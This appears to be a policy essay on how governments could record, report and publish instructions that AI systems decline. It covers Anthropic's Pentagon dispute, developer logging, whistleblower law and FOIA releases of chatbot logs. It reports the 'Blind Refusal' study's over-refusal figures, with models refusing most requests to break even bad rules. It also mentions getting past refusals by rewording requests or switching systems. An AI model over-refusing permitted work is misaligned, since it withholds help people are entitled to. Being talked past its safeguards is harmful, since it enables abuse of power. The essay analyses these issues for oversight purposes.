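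Suppose an AI system refused an order to hack an opposition party's computers. In Australia, the order would probably count as a proposed operation, which the committee is not allowed to review. In Britain, the committee might be able to review it once the plan had been abandoned, but only if the prime minister agreed, and the order may have come from the prime minister's own office.

Malik and colleagues prefer Canada's law, which was not among the six they scored. It lets a minister stop a committee of parliamentarians from reviewing an ongoing activity if the review would do harm, but the minister has to give reasons, and the committee can begin once the activity ends. The researchers would add a duty to hand over the record at the start. A minister could then delay a review of the hacking order but could not hide that somebody had given it.

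A 72-hour deadline for reporting refusals would be less demanding than one the Pentagon already meets. Under American law, the defence secretary has 48 hours to notify Congress of a sensitive military operation, such as a raid to capture or kill a particular person, though offensive cyber operations need only appear in a quarterly briefing.

The proposal's designers acknowledge that if the deadline starts only when the government finishes its legal review, a government can avoid the duty by never finishing. They would instead start the deadline when somebody authorises the weapon. The deadline for reporting a refusal should likewise start when the software records that the AI system declined. If an agency had to classify the event first, it could label the refusal a technical error and report nothing.

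### The Pentagon's incident reports

A House subcommittee's draft of the annual defence bill, released in May 2026, would have the Pentagon collect, track and analyse reports of military AI incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. No federal programme currently does this comprehensively.

The draft defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse than it should. The definition does not mention refusals. A mistaken refusal that delays a mission could count as poor performance, but a correct refusal seems to fit none of the three descriptions because the system is staying within its limits. Unless Congress changed the definition, the Pentagon might therefore collect reports of its AI refusing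 too much but no reports of it refusing an unlawful order.

Circumvention of a refusal is more likely to appear in the reports, because the draft also covers vulnerabilities, including any weakness that people could exploit to produce unauthorised behaviour. A soldier who discovered that rewording an unlawful request got it past the model could report that through a protected channel, which the draft would provide for troops, civilian staff and contractors.

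The reports would go to an official whom the defence secretary chooses. Banks and Gillibrand's Senate bill has the same limitation. It would give large contractors 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report worrying conduct by a model, but the reports would go to the Pentagon and not to Congress, as Vincent explains. If the secretary's own office gave an improper order, outsiders would not learn of it through either measure.

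The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). It is not clear whether the bill still included the incident programme. In early December Congress was still negotiating over the annual defence bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026).

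### Constitutional objections

A president could object that the Constitution puts him in charge of the executive branch, so Congress cannot make his staff or software report on him. Justice Department lawyers under presidents of both parties have argued that Congress may not grant officials a right to give it classified information without their superiors' approval. The department's 2026 opinion against the Presidential Records Act suggests the department would also oppose automatic forwarding of refusals.

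Defenders can point to the many reports that Congress already requires, including those on covert action and sensitive military operations. Having to send a report does not limit what the president can decide. Congress also needs to know what agencies are doing in order to write laws and approve their budgets, and the Supreme Court has long recognised its power to investigate for those purposes.

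The limits on Congress's power make automatic forwarding easier to defend, but they also limit its effect mainly to informing legislators. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. A committee that learned of the aide's request could hold a hearing or propose a law, but it could not order the tax agency to leave the donors alone.

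Confidential advice is a harder problem, because if every refusal went to a committee, an aide might be afraid to ask a chatbot whether a plan was legal, and might go ahead without asking. Presidents need aides who can raise bad ideas and be talked out of them. The courts protect such conversations to some extent, though in 1974 the Supreme Court made Nixon surrender his tapes for a criminal trial.

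Forwarding only refused instructions to act would protect most conversations in which officials seek advice. "May we audit the other party's donors?" is a request for advice, whereas "open audits of them" is an order. Some requests fall in between, such as asking a chatbot to draft the order. An aide could also disguise an order as a question, but an agent that only answered the question would not open any audits.

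Sending refusals only to an inspector general avoids much of the constitutional argument, because inspectors general belong to the executive branch. But a president can dismiss them more easily than other overseers. A compromise would give the inspector general the full text and tell the committees only the agency and date of each refusal, which is about as much as Atkinson told Congress in September 2019.

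## What developers know and may disclose

Inspectors general and committees mostly depend on agencies for records of AI refusals, and the agencies answer to the president. The developer is outside the executive branch. If the company that trained the tax agent saw the aide's request to audit donors, it might be able to tell Congress even after the agency had deleted its own log. Whether the company saw the request depends mostly on whose computers run the model.

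### Three ways to run a model

| Who runs the model | What the developer can see | What the developer can keep | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The full request, at least while answering it | Often about 30 days of requests, or none under zero data retention | The agency |
| A cloud company | Usually nothing | Nothing | The agency, and sometimes the cloud company |
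| The agency, on a government or classified network | Nothing, unless the agency shares it | Nothing | The agency and its contractors |

A developer that runs the model itself usually keeps requests for a while so it can investigate misuse. In 2025, when businesses connected their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI kept their requests for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic also deleted most business requests within 30 days, but could keep one for up to two years if an automated check flagged it as breaking the company's usage policy.

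Zero data retention removes that storage period. The developer's computers still have to process the aide's words to answer them, and can run an automated check at the same time, but the developer's staff have nothing to read afterwards. Anthropic's terms let it keep the result of the check even for customers with zero data retention, so it might know that somebody at the tax agency had triggered a warning on a certain day, but not that the person wanted to audit donors.

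Agencies have good reasons to want zero data retention in their contracts, since taxpayers' files are safer if fewer companies hold copies. But it also prevents investigators from getting chats from the AI company. In 2025 a court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. The order did not cover customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no chats of theirs to preserve. Forethought cites such contracts as one reason companies are badly placed to police how governments use AI.

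If a cloud company runs the model, the developer typically sees even less. According to Amazon's documentation, developers whose models run on its Bedrock service cannot see customers' requests, and Bedrock does not store those requests by default. Customers can turn on logging, but the logs go to their own storage. Microsoft likewise tells customers that OpenAI cannot see what they send to OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft may keep some requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, so the cloud company can know more about a refusal than the developer does.

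The best public evidence about classified networks comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies. Once Anthropic delivers the model, it cannot see the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either. Anthropic's limits on military use are therefore contract terms that it has no technical means of enforcing.

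The risk scores could still help an inspector general find suspicious requests if the Pentagon also kept the text. Anthropic would know about those requests only if somebody told it.

Officials sometimes tell developers about mistaken refusals because they want them fixed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. An aide would be unlikely to seek the same help from the developer after a model refused to help get donors audited.

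A developer can negotiate to see more of how a government uses its models. When OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement in February 2026, it said it would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safeguards and involve OpenAI staff with security clearances. Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff that The Information published. Even if the safeguards work well, cleared staff who see an improper request may not be free to describe it.

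### What a developer may tell outsiders

Anthropic's standard commercial terms treat whatever a customer types as the customer's confidential information. If the tax agency had signed those terms, Anthropic could not simply publish the aide's request, but it could disclose the request if a court or a congressional subpoena required it.

Government contracts can restrict disclosure more strictly. A standard Pentagon clause forbids a contractor from releasing even unclassified information about a contract without the contracting officer's written approval, unless the information is already public. A company doing classified work also needs government approval before it tells the public anything about the contract. Disclosing the classified content of a request can be a crime.

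Tax law also makes it confidential whether the agency is auditing a taxpayer or plans to, so a developer that published the aide's list of donors could be committing a crime against the people it meant to warn. But the same law lets anyone with authorised access to tax information give it to the congressional tax committees if they believe it may show misconduct or abuse of taxpayers. An engineer who had authorised access to the aide's request could therefore give it to those committees with the names included, but not to a newspaper.

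Contractors must also report some crimes to inspectors general, including fraud, bribery and similar offences connected with their own contracts. This duty does not require a developer to report that an official tried to misuse its model. Congress could extend the duty to such attempts, but a developer with zero data retention would rarely have anything to report.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

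Anthropic knew about one thing the Pentagon wanted because the Pentagon asked for it in contract negotiations. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks people by itself.

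For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil website, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

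On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

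Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. One law he used defines this as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, justified the designation in a four-page memo that called Anthropic hostile and complained about its statements to the press. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

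Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations while the case continued.

On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

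Lin made her ruling final in August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters reported that the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to exclude a company that would not allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

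Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Going into December, the Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain under one law, while Lin's ruling blocked the measures she had reviewed.

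### When the developer asks a question

The lawsuit also revealed that Michael had criticized Anthropic in his memo for trying to find out about a military operation. He wrote that the company's leaders had questioned the use of Claude while operations were under way. He later explained that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had raised the matter with a software supplier to the Pentagon.

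The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. A developer that cannot see its customer's requests can only ask about them. Here the Pentagon took a question as a sign of hostility, so other developers may decide it is safer not to ask.

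### How close this comes to resigning in protest

Anthropic's refusal is the closest the AI industry has come to a public resignation. The company explained its reasons and suffered for refusing, and people who had never heard of GenAI.mil learned what the Pentagon wanted.

The company told the court that the government's measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The total loss would be at least ten times the most its Pentagon agreement could have paid. More than 100 worried business customers asked about the measures, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

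The loss was probably smaller. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that agencies had not cancelled its contracts, which Lin attributed to her injunction. Officials also kept working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it in the spring. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration was still "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic in September.

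Anthropic may also have gained admirers and customers by refusing, though Amodei could hardly have counted on a judge suspending most of the punishment within a month.

JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Nixon likewise found someone else willing to act on his third try at firing Cox.

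Anthropic's refusal differed from a resignation mainly because it concerned terms of use, not a single instruction. The public learned that the Pentagon wanted no contractual limits beyond the law, but not whether any official had ever told Claude to spy on Americans, and Anthropic had no means of knowing. In the tax example, the developer would have refused to sell the agent without a ban on political audits, months before the aide typed anything. Congress can learn from such a refusal that a rule is missing, but not that a particular official has broken one.

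### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company can learn about a customer's conduct from outsiders, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The recordings covered much of the population of Gaza and the West Bank.

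Microsoft announced in May that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own computers. After the Guardian's report, it ordered another review, this time with an outside law firm.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September that the reviewers had not opened the customer's files because of the company's privacy commitments. They had examined Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails, and found support for parts of the story, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then cut off some of the services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

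Microsoft's invoices showed how much storage the customer was using, but not that the files were recordings of civilians. Similarly, even a developer with zero data retention might be able to confirm a story about the tax agency by checking when the account was active and which services it used, but only after somebody had leaked it.

The cut-off did little to block the unit. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Microsoft was also dealing with a foreign military, whereas an American agency could have invoked American secrecy law against the company and threatened its many other government contracts.

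### Reports on misuse by governments

Developers already publish some of what officials ask their models to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have issued reports on accounts they link to foreign governments, mostly those of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations.

An OpenAI report from February 2026 comes close to publishing a declined instruction. It describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later returned for help with a report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

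OpenAI could report this case because the user had an ordinary account, whose conversations the company could read. It had no contract with the Chinese police to lose, and American officials were unlikely to object.

None of the developers' best-known reports accuses an American agency. This is weak evidence that American officials don't misuse their AI accounts, because the reports would probably look much the same if they did. Agencies buy access under contracts that limit what developers can see, and the companies' investigators concentrate on foreign threats. A company that wanted the government's business would also have little reason to look for misuse by American officials.

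American technology companies can name their own government when they have the evidence. In November 2022 Meta announced that it had removed a network of fake Facebook and Instagram accounts and traced it to people associated with the US military. But Meta ran the platform and could examine the accounts, whereas a developer does not have that access to a model on a classified network.

### Employees who know more than the company says

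A developer may stay silent about something its employees have seen, perhaps to avoid upsetting a customer. For example, an engineer fixing the agent at the tax agency might read the aide's request. Employees can also resign in protest, as an OpenAI executive did over the Pentagon agreement, according to a headline in Analytics Insight's *Anthropic sues US Defence Department over supply chain risk label*.

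Speaking out can be expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he would not promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI relented after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report any violation of federal law connected with AI development or use. It would also protect them if they report a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security. In either case, they would need only a reasonable belief that they were right.

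*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) lists the people an employee could tell: managers with power to act, the attorney general, regulators, law enforcement and any member of Congress. A company that retaliated might have to reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages, and it could not use a confidentiality agreement to punish the disclosure.

The bill would probably protect the engineer who told a senator about the aide, because the law forbids White House staff to request audits and the bill is not limited to violations by the employer. It would not protect an engineer who told a newspaper or one who refused to retrain the agent to open the audits. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect refusals of unlawful orders, and to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

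The government may be a greater threat to the engineer than the employer is. The bill targets retaliation by employers, and the terms that Gitau and colleagues describe would not stop an agency from revoking the engineer's security clearance or prosecutors from bringing charges over classified information. The attorney general, one of the officials permitted to receive disclosures, also works for the president.

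Existing law already provides some of the bill's protections for reporting misuse by a government customer. Employees of federal contractors can report to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials any lawbreaking or abuse of authority connected with a contract. Separate rules apply to work for intelligence agencies. The bill mainly extends protection to warnings about dangerous but legal uses of AI, and to AI companies' staff whose work doesn't involve a government contract.

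Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill in early December.

### Should companies report on officials?

A developer that depends on government contracts is an unreliable watchdog, because it may report a weak president's aides but keep quiet about a vindictive president's. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the government could take similar action against them without any prior findings or process. A legal duty to report would help, since a company could tell an angry government customer that the law required the report.

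The democratic objection is harder to answer. Voters did not choose Amodei, and they can remove a president whose policies they dislike. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses. Michael made a similar complaint, saying Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to the limits.

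This objection is strongest against a company that decides what the military may do. It is weaker against one that reports an official's request to an inspector general, because officials and legislators still decide whether the request was proper. Even then, the company's training influences which requests its model refuses, and so which officials come under suspicion. The public would have less reason to worry if Congress wrote the list of requests that developers had to report.

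Judges have also taken the security objection seriously. At the May 2026 hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In September the majority worried that an overly constrained model might stop working unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. This concern counts against some AI refusals, whether or not anyone reports them. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and the government shifted to arguing that the company might tamper with a new version.

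Reporting creates a different danger, because a developer that stored an intelligence agency's requests would hold a record of what the agency knew and whom it was watching, and foreign spies would try to steal it. When the developer runs the model, it could instead keep only a daily count of refusals and a fingerprint of each refused request. An inspector general could use these to check whether the agency's log was complete, without the developer storing the text of any request. On a classified network, the agency would have to send out the counts and fingerprints itself.

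## Publishing declined instructions and what it would cost

An inspector general or a developer may learn what the aide asked for and still be forbidden to tell the donors. If the government had to publish declined instructions, the donors could read the request themselves, much as they could read the resigning official's letter. But publication could reveal lawful plans and embarrass people who had done nothing wrong. The severity of that harm depends on how much of each refusal the government publishes, and how soon.

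### Four forms of release

The government could publish a declined instruction in full, with redactions, or after a delay of several years, or it could publish counts of refusals by agency and reason.

| Release in the tax example | What a citizen learns | What a journalist learns | What an adversary learns, such as a foreign spy or a tax fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text: a White House aide told tax agent 3.2 to "find the other party's donors and open audits of them"; refused at 14:10; 12 audits opened at 15:05 | The White House wanted its opponents audited | Where to start asking questions, and that somebody got around the refusal | Which version the agency runs, what it can do and which wording fails |
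| Redacted text: "find [removed] and open audits of them" | Somebody ordered a group of audits and the AI system refused | A date and a task number to ask about | Very little |
| Counts: "Tax agency, March: 412 refusals, 3 because the requester may not request audits" | There were three forbidden requests for audits | A reason to ask who made them | Almost nothing |
| Full text after five years | What the White House wanted, but only after another presidential election | A story about people who have probably left office | Details of a system the agency has probably replaced |

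When a declined instruction is redacted, the choice of words to remove matters most. If the tax agency removes "the other party's donors" from an instruction, the rest could describe a routine job. Someone outside the agency could do the redacting instead. In their proposal on autonomous cyber weapons, Malik and colleagues would have the legislature's oversight committee publish a redacted finding. They borrow this from British practice, in which the prime minister reviews the committee's text first, so the executive would still have some control over what is published.

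Counts of refusals are informative only if the categories are narrow. If the tax agency's systems refuse about 400 requests a month, the total will typically vary by about 20 in either direction by chance, and nobody would notice three extra refusals. Three would stand out in a category that normally has none. However, statistical offices often withhold very small counts to protect people's identities, which would hide those three refusals.

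A five-year delay in publication could outlast the time limit for prosecuting the aide. The government could combine the forms of publication by releasing counts of declined instructions the next month, a redacted text within a year and the rest later.

### Chatbot records that are already public

Journalists have already obtained officials' exchanges with chatbots under freedom-of-information laws, which let people request records from public bodies. In January 2025, New Scientist requested the complete ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology withheld it on 11 February, according to its *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). The Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025) explains that the history would have included personal conversations.

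A second request, made the same day, covered only what Kyle had typed as a minister. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology released those prompts and the replies a month later (*Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). According to The Independent, Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach a wide audience and what "quantum" meant.

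Requests for government ChatGPT conversations date back to at least April 2023, when Terse (2023), in *ChatGPT chat history*, asked Seattle's police for theirs. New Scientist later described its own request as "believed to be a world-first test" of whether freedom of information laws cover chatbots, as quoted by Willison (2025) in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*.

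According to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*, British ministers' web searches usually stay private because of a ruling that a search produces no new information. A department might argue the same about an AI refusal, since the official got nothing useful from it. But the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information in Britain, considers both prompts and answers to be covered when staff use AI for work. Under the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, a public body must search the AI tool if it keeps past conversations. The body can still turn down a request that would cost too much or burden its staff excessively.

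Departments can't search conversations that nobody kept. Thousands of British civil servants used Redbox, the government's own chatbot, and departments told New Scientist that they kept no record of the prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). Kyle's chats on a commercial product were therefore easier to obtain than his officials' chats on Redbox.

The largest release so far may be in Washington State. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, describes thousands of pages that two public broadcasters obtained after asking nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs. Most of the chats were mundane requests, such as fixing code or softening an email. The cities redacted some material, including details of an active police investigation and code for tracking homeless encampments. One employee gave ChatGPT the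 campaign website of their boss's political opponent and asked for arguments against voting for that candidate.

Sanford's story mentions no AI refusals. The most troubling request came to light because the cities released whole logs, and a release limited to declined instructions might have missed it. A later story about a Bellingham employee who had allegedly used ChatGPT to favour one company for a city contract led to an investigation, according to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*. A procurement fraud expert thought the exchanges sounded like a "major red flag" but would not draw a legal conclusion without all the facts. The story, which APTA reposted, adds that the employee's motive was unclear and the records suggested no financial incentive.

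American campaigners have had to sue federal agencies for records about AI. Democracy Forward sued four agencies in October 2025 after they failed to answer requests about using AI to write regulations, according to Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus*. American Oversight (2026) later sued over the influence of companies such as Palantir on agencies' data, and Protect Democracy (2026) sued over the executive branch's actions on advanced AI models. These cases concern policies and contracts, so they do not test whether an agency must release an instruction that an AI declined.

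A different kind of lawsuit has revealed federal officials' actual prompts. Scholarly associations sued after the government cancelled humanities grants, and documents they obtained for the case showed how staff of DOGE, the cost-cutting project, had chosen grants to cut, according to ACLS (2026). One exhibit listed the questions two DOGE employees asked ChatGPT to find out whether grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, as Fortune (2026) reported. If ChatGPT had refused and the grants had survived, the scholars would have had no loss to sue over and no way to demand the prompts.

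### What American law lets the government withhold

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. It does not cover the president's immediate staff, so a journalist seeking the aide's instruction would have to request it from the tax agency rather than the White House.

One exemption protects properly classified information. Officials may not classify something to hide a breach of the law, but judges usually defer to an agency that explains the specific harm a release would do. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a court in April 2026 let the Commerce Department withhold proposals to put foreign companies on an export-restriction list, partly because they could reveal the targets of American intelligence. The aide's instruction contains no such information. Tax law would keep the audited donors' names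 confidential, but the instruction names no one.

Another exemption covers deliberative material, meaning the advice, drafts and recommendations that officials produce before a decision. The tax agency could argue that the aide had only proposed an idea that the agency never adopted. In 2021, in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club*, the Supreme Court ruled that draft opinions on protected species could stay secret even though the government never finalized them.

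The journalist could reply that "open audits of them" is an order, not advice. The agency would also have to show that it reasonably foresees harm from the release. Some judges refuse to let this protection hide official misconduct, though they disagree about whether that applies to FOIA requests. The journalist seems to have the better argument, but winning might take years of litigation.

Executive privilege is the president's constitutional claim to keep some communications confidential, mainly those with close advisers about presidential decisions. In the case over Nixon's tapes, the need for evidence in a criminal trial outweighed the privilege. A journalist using FOIA cannot argue from need in this way, because courts do not weigh a requester's particular need under the act. The privilege is a weak basis for withholding the aide's instruction, since the aide was giving an order to an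 agency. It would be a much stronger basis if the aide had asked a White House chatbot to draft options for the president.

Congress could pass a law requiring publication despite FOIA's exemptions, but it could not override a valid claim of executive privilege. The Presidential Records Act already provides for delayed release of records from the White House's own chatbots. The public can request many presidential records five years after a president leaves office, though the president can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years. The records have to survive until then. In *AHA v. Trump* (2026), the American Historical Association challenged the administration's rejection of the act and asked a judge to protect the record "before it is forever lost".

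### Secrets and frank questions

Suppose an intelligence agency asks a model to plan the sabotage of a foreign power station, and the model declines. The operation may be lawful, and publishing the request would warn the target. Publishing only the number of refusals in each category could also reveal plans. If refusals under "attacks on power grids" rose from two a month to 60, a foreign government would start checking its power stations.

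For secret work, the government could publish a single yearly total of declined instructions and give their text only to committees that may see classified material. US intelligence agencies already publish yearly estimates of how many people they target under certain surveillance laws, without naming them. Publishing only the total would reduce the risk of revealing secrets, but the public would learn almost nothing about individual orders. An executive would also be tempted to classify more requests, so the exception should depend on what the request contains, and someone outside the agency should check whether it applies.

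Publication could also stop officials from asking frank questions. Sanford reports that one Bellingham employee told ChatGPT about "having trouble convincing the local government that I work for to fund climate action". The employee might not have typed that if they had expected to read it in a newspaper. The New World asked whether Kyle's experience would stop politicians from using AI at all.

Most of these questions would never appear in a publication limited to AI refusals, because chatbots answer them. Leaving out requests for advice would keep more of them private. Some instructions would still be awkward to publish, such as an investigator's request, refused by an AI agent, to set up a fake company for an undercover operation. That request should stay secret at least until the operation ends.

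### When a refusal is not a sign of wrongdoing

Readers may mistakenly assume that an official whose request an AI system refused was doing something wrong. In *Blind Refusal*, a study by Pattison and colleagues, models refused to help break bad rules nearly as often as they refused to help break good ones.

The researchers used an AI model to write 1,290 short requests for help breaking a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and came from someone entitled to make it. In the others, the rule-maker had no authority, the rule was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, military commanders, employers and landlords. Automated checks rejected cases in which a reasonable person could defend a supposedly bad rule, and two human reviewers each approved 98% of a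 sample of 200.

Another model, GPT-5.4, classified the 18 configurations' replies without being told which model had written them. Two people checked 200 of its decisions about whether a reply helped, deflected or refused outright, and agreed with nearly all of them.

| Result | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Did not help break a bad rule | 75.4% (14,650 of 19,430) |
| Did not help break a bad rule, where helping needed no dangerous knowledge | 59.6% |
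| Did not help break a good rule | 95.8% |

These figures include replies that offered sympathy or alternatives but not the help requested. An agency would have to decide whether to count such replies as refusals, since they may not contain an explicit refusal.

The models refused 95.8% of requests when the rule was good and 75.4% when it was bad, so they were only about 1.3 times as likely to refuse when the rule was good. If half of all such requests concerned good rules, a refusal would raise the chance that the rule was good from 50% to just 56%. The earlier invented example assumed that an AI system was 45 times as likely to refuse an unlawful order as a lawful one. The two ratios measure different things, because everyone in the study was asking to break a rule and most officials are not. But the study shows that we can learn little from a refusal when a model reacts to the mention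 of rule-breaking and not to the reasons for it.

In government, publication could therefore hurt the people who resist improper orders. Suppose the clerk who received the aide's 40 names asks an AI system how to keep those files out of the audit queue without the manager noticing. If the system declines, a published entry would make the clerk look like the wrongdoer.

Pattison and colleagues' test cases were synthetic, and the models received no information about the workplace or its laws. An agency's own system might do better. The cases were also deliberately clear, so the study does not show what models do when people would disagree about the rule.

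An agency could reduce unfair suspicion by having a reviewer judge each refusal before publishing its text, and by naming only senior officials. In the earlier example, 198 of 288 refusals were mistaken, so the agency would count most refusals without publishing their text. Reviewing every refusal would create the same workload that inspectors general would face if refusals were forwarded to them. It would also give the reviewer power over what the public sees, which is a good reason not to let the requester's own agency choose the reviewer.

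### Unlogged systems and lessons for the next requester

Publishing declined instructions would give officials another reason to use systems that keep no log. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, used ChatGPT and Claude for work without logging in, so the city had no chats of hers to release. Lund told Sanford that the work was "transitory" and that she now makes sure to log in. According to ASALH's *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment*, the plaintiffs in the humanities grants case say that DOGE and agency staff broke federal records law by discussing the cuts on Signal.

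But an unlogged chatbot can do only part of what the aide wants. The aide could use a personal account to draft a list of donors, but would need the agency's own systems or a member of its staff to open audits. Agencies can also restrict the alternatives. Everett, the other city in Sanford's story, now tells employees to use Microsoft's Copilot and to apply for an exemption before using anything else. Publication would therefore probably move more conversations than actions away from logged systems.

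Published refusals could also teach officials which requests get through, because every aide would be able to learn from other aides' attempts as well as their own. In the tax example, a full entry would show the next aide that the tax agent refused at 14:10 and that a second system supplied the names at 14:31.

Publishing the reason for a refusal without the exact wording would reveal less about the model's weaknesses. Delaying publication until the agency has replaced the model would also help. Researchers and developers could learn from the published cases too, and might teach the second system to recognise a list of donors. It is hard to predict whether officials or developers would benefit more, but officials would have the advantage until developers fixed a known weakness.

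### Pressure for models that refuse less

If the government published counts by supplier, the developer with the most refusals might look principled to some readers and obstructive to its customers. An agency that wanted to avoid embarrassing entries could buy a model that refuses less. Pattison and colleagues found that a version of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% of requests to break bad rules, while Grok 4 helped with 58%. Grok 4 was not much better at telling good rules from bad ones, since it also helped with 33.5% of requests to break good rules, against an average of 4.2% for all the models.

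A low count of declined instructions could mean that an agency made few improper requests or that its model obeyed them. To let readers tell which, the government would also need to publish how often each model refused a fixed set of unlawful test orders.

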